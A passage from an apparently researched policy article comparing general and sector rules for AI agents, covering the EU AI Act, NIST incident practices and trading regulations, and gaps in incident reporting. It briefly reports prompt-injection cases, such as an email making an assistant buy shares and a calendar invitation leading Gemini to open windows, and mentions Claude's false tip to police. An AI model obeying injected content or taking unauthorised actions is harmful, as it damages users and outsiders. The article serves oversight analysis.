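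The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The provider of the recruiter's system therefore has another year to meet the requirements.

Developers of the largest general-purpose models already have binding duties to test their models against attacks, protect them and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties could help in all three domains, because the same model may run an email assistant, plan a robot's work and choose trades. But the model's developer doesn't control which permissions a customer gives the agent.

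### Which rules are binding?

| Instrument | Status | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Voluntary | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative by NIST | Voluntary | Developers, standards bodies and researchers |
| Incident practices by NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Organisations that train or test very capable agents |
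| UK and Canadian advice | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use agents |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed | Providers and professional users of AI in the EU |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 20, 2027 | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of machines |
| Rule 15c3-5 | Binding | US brokers with market access |
| RTS 6 | Binding | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm |

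Voluntary guidance can still have some force. A company can write it into a contract, and after an accident a court may ask why a company ignored advice from six national agencies. But a company that ignores the guidance and has no accident will usually face no consequences.

### The case for general rules

Supporters of general rules can point out that an agent often works across several sectors, while each regulator sees only part of what the agent does. For example, if a malicious email makes an assistant buy shares, the broker and the AI company may each see too little to recognise the attack.

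NIST's work on identity could help here. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) explains that agents may run continuously and use several systems in sequence, which makes it harder to decide how to authenticate them, limit their permissions and audit their actions. If every order carried a standard identifier for the agent and its task, the broker and the AI company could match their records after a suspicious purchase. A financial regulator could require brokers to record such an identifier, but it couldn't easily make email providers do the same.

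General rules also cover things that no sector regulator has taken responsibility for. NIST, NSA and CISA include unauthorised financial transactions, physical movements and contact with outsiders in a single definition of a control incident. Researchers used a calendar invitation to make Gemini open an apartment's windows. This attack involved an office tool, a language model and a household motor, so it is hard to say which sector's rules should have prevented it.

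### The case for sector rules

Sector rules are much easier to check than the joint guidance. RTS 6 requires an alert within five seconds of a problem, which an inspector can time. The joint guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices for designing, building and running agents, but none sets a numerical limit. For example, it recommends limiting an agent's rate of activity without suggesting a rate.

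This vagueness is partly unavoidable, because no single rate would suit both an email assistant and a trading system. Testing is also immature. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". A regulator can check whether a broker blocked an order above its limit, but it can't enforce a requirement to be secure if nobody can tell whether a product meets it.

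Sector rules also specify who is responsible. Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year, and Knight Capital paid $12 million after its controls failed. Gunter Ollmann, an executive at the security company Cobalt Labs, welcomes NIST's work but told SiliconANGLE that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" and called for continuous testing alongside them. He isn't arguing for sector rules, but those rules are currently better at making companies test. RTS 6 requires testing before a firm releases an algorithm, while a company can ignore NIST's advice on testing without penalty.

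Sector rules have less of an advantage over general rules than they seem to in some places, since Rule 15c3-5 lets brokers choose their own thresholds and didn't prevent Knight's loss. General rules can also be binding. The EU AI Act makes the provider responsible and allows fines for most breaches of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

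The sector rules should therefore keep setting the limits. A general rule can't sensibly specify both the speed of a robot arm and the size of a share order. General rules are more useful for what an agent carries from one sector to another, including its identity, its permissions and the record of what it has done. The current documents cover all three, but little makes companies follow them outside the EU.

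### What neither covers

The clearest gap is incident reporting for assistants, which was slow after Claude's false tip to the police. The US incident practices recommend but don't require telling the affected parties and the government, and no US federal rule appears to require it. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but the definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip caught by a spam filter would not qualify.

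The EU has more reporting duties, but they leave gaps too:

- The AI Act's duties cover serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights law. Many unwanted emails, purchases and form submissions would fall short of that.
- Data protection law normally gives a company 72 hours to report a leak of personal data after discovering it. This covers many hijacked mailboxes, but not a deleted project plan or a mistaken order. The company may also never discover a leak that happens on the AI provider's servers.
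- The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. An assistant that submits a form without an attacker's help doesn't fit that description.

Reporting duties that depend on the cause of an incident are a problem, because the cause is often the last thing a company finds out. A duty based on the effect would be simpler. For example, a rule could require a company to report any unauthorised action by its agent that affects an outsider. The rule would need a minimum level of harm, to exclude cases such as a misdirected meeting invitation, and setting that minimum would be difficult. NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores for incidents as an area for future work, and in May Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, were still "sketching the problem space".

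Near misses are even less likely to become public. The October practices define them and suggest learning from them, but developers can keep them private. Similarly, robot manufacturers don't have to publish every protective stop, nor brokers every blocked order. But researchers know so little about how often things go wrong with assistants that even a rough count would help.

People outside the company also have few rights. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This criticism is a little harsh if it concerns only the text, which recommends coordinating with affected parties and giving them a way to report problems. But the practices are voluntary, so a small business whose website an agent has damaged can't use them to demand the agent's logs, and without the logs it may not be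 able to prove whose agent was responsible.

None of these rules requires private customers to test an agent before connecting it to their mailbox, home or brokerage account. Expecting most customers to do so would be unrealistic. The companies that offer the connections are better able to test them and set safe defaults.
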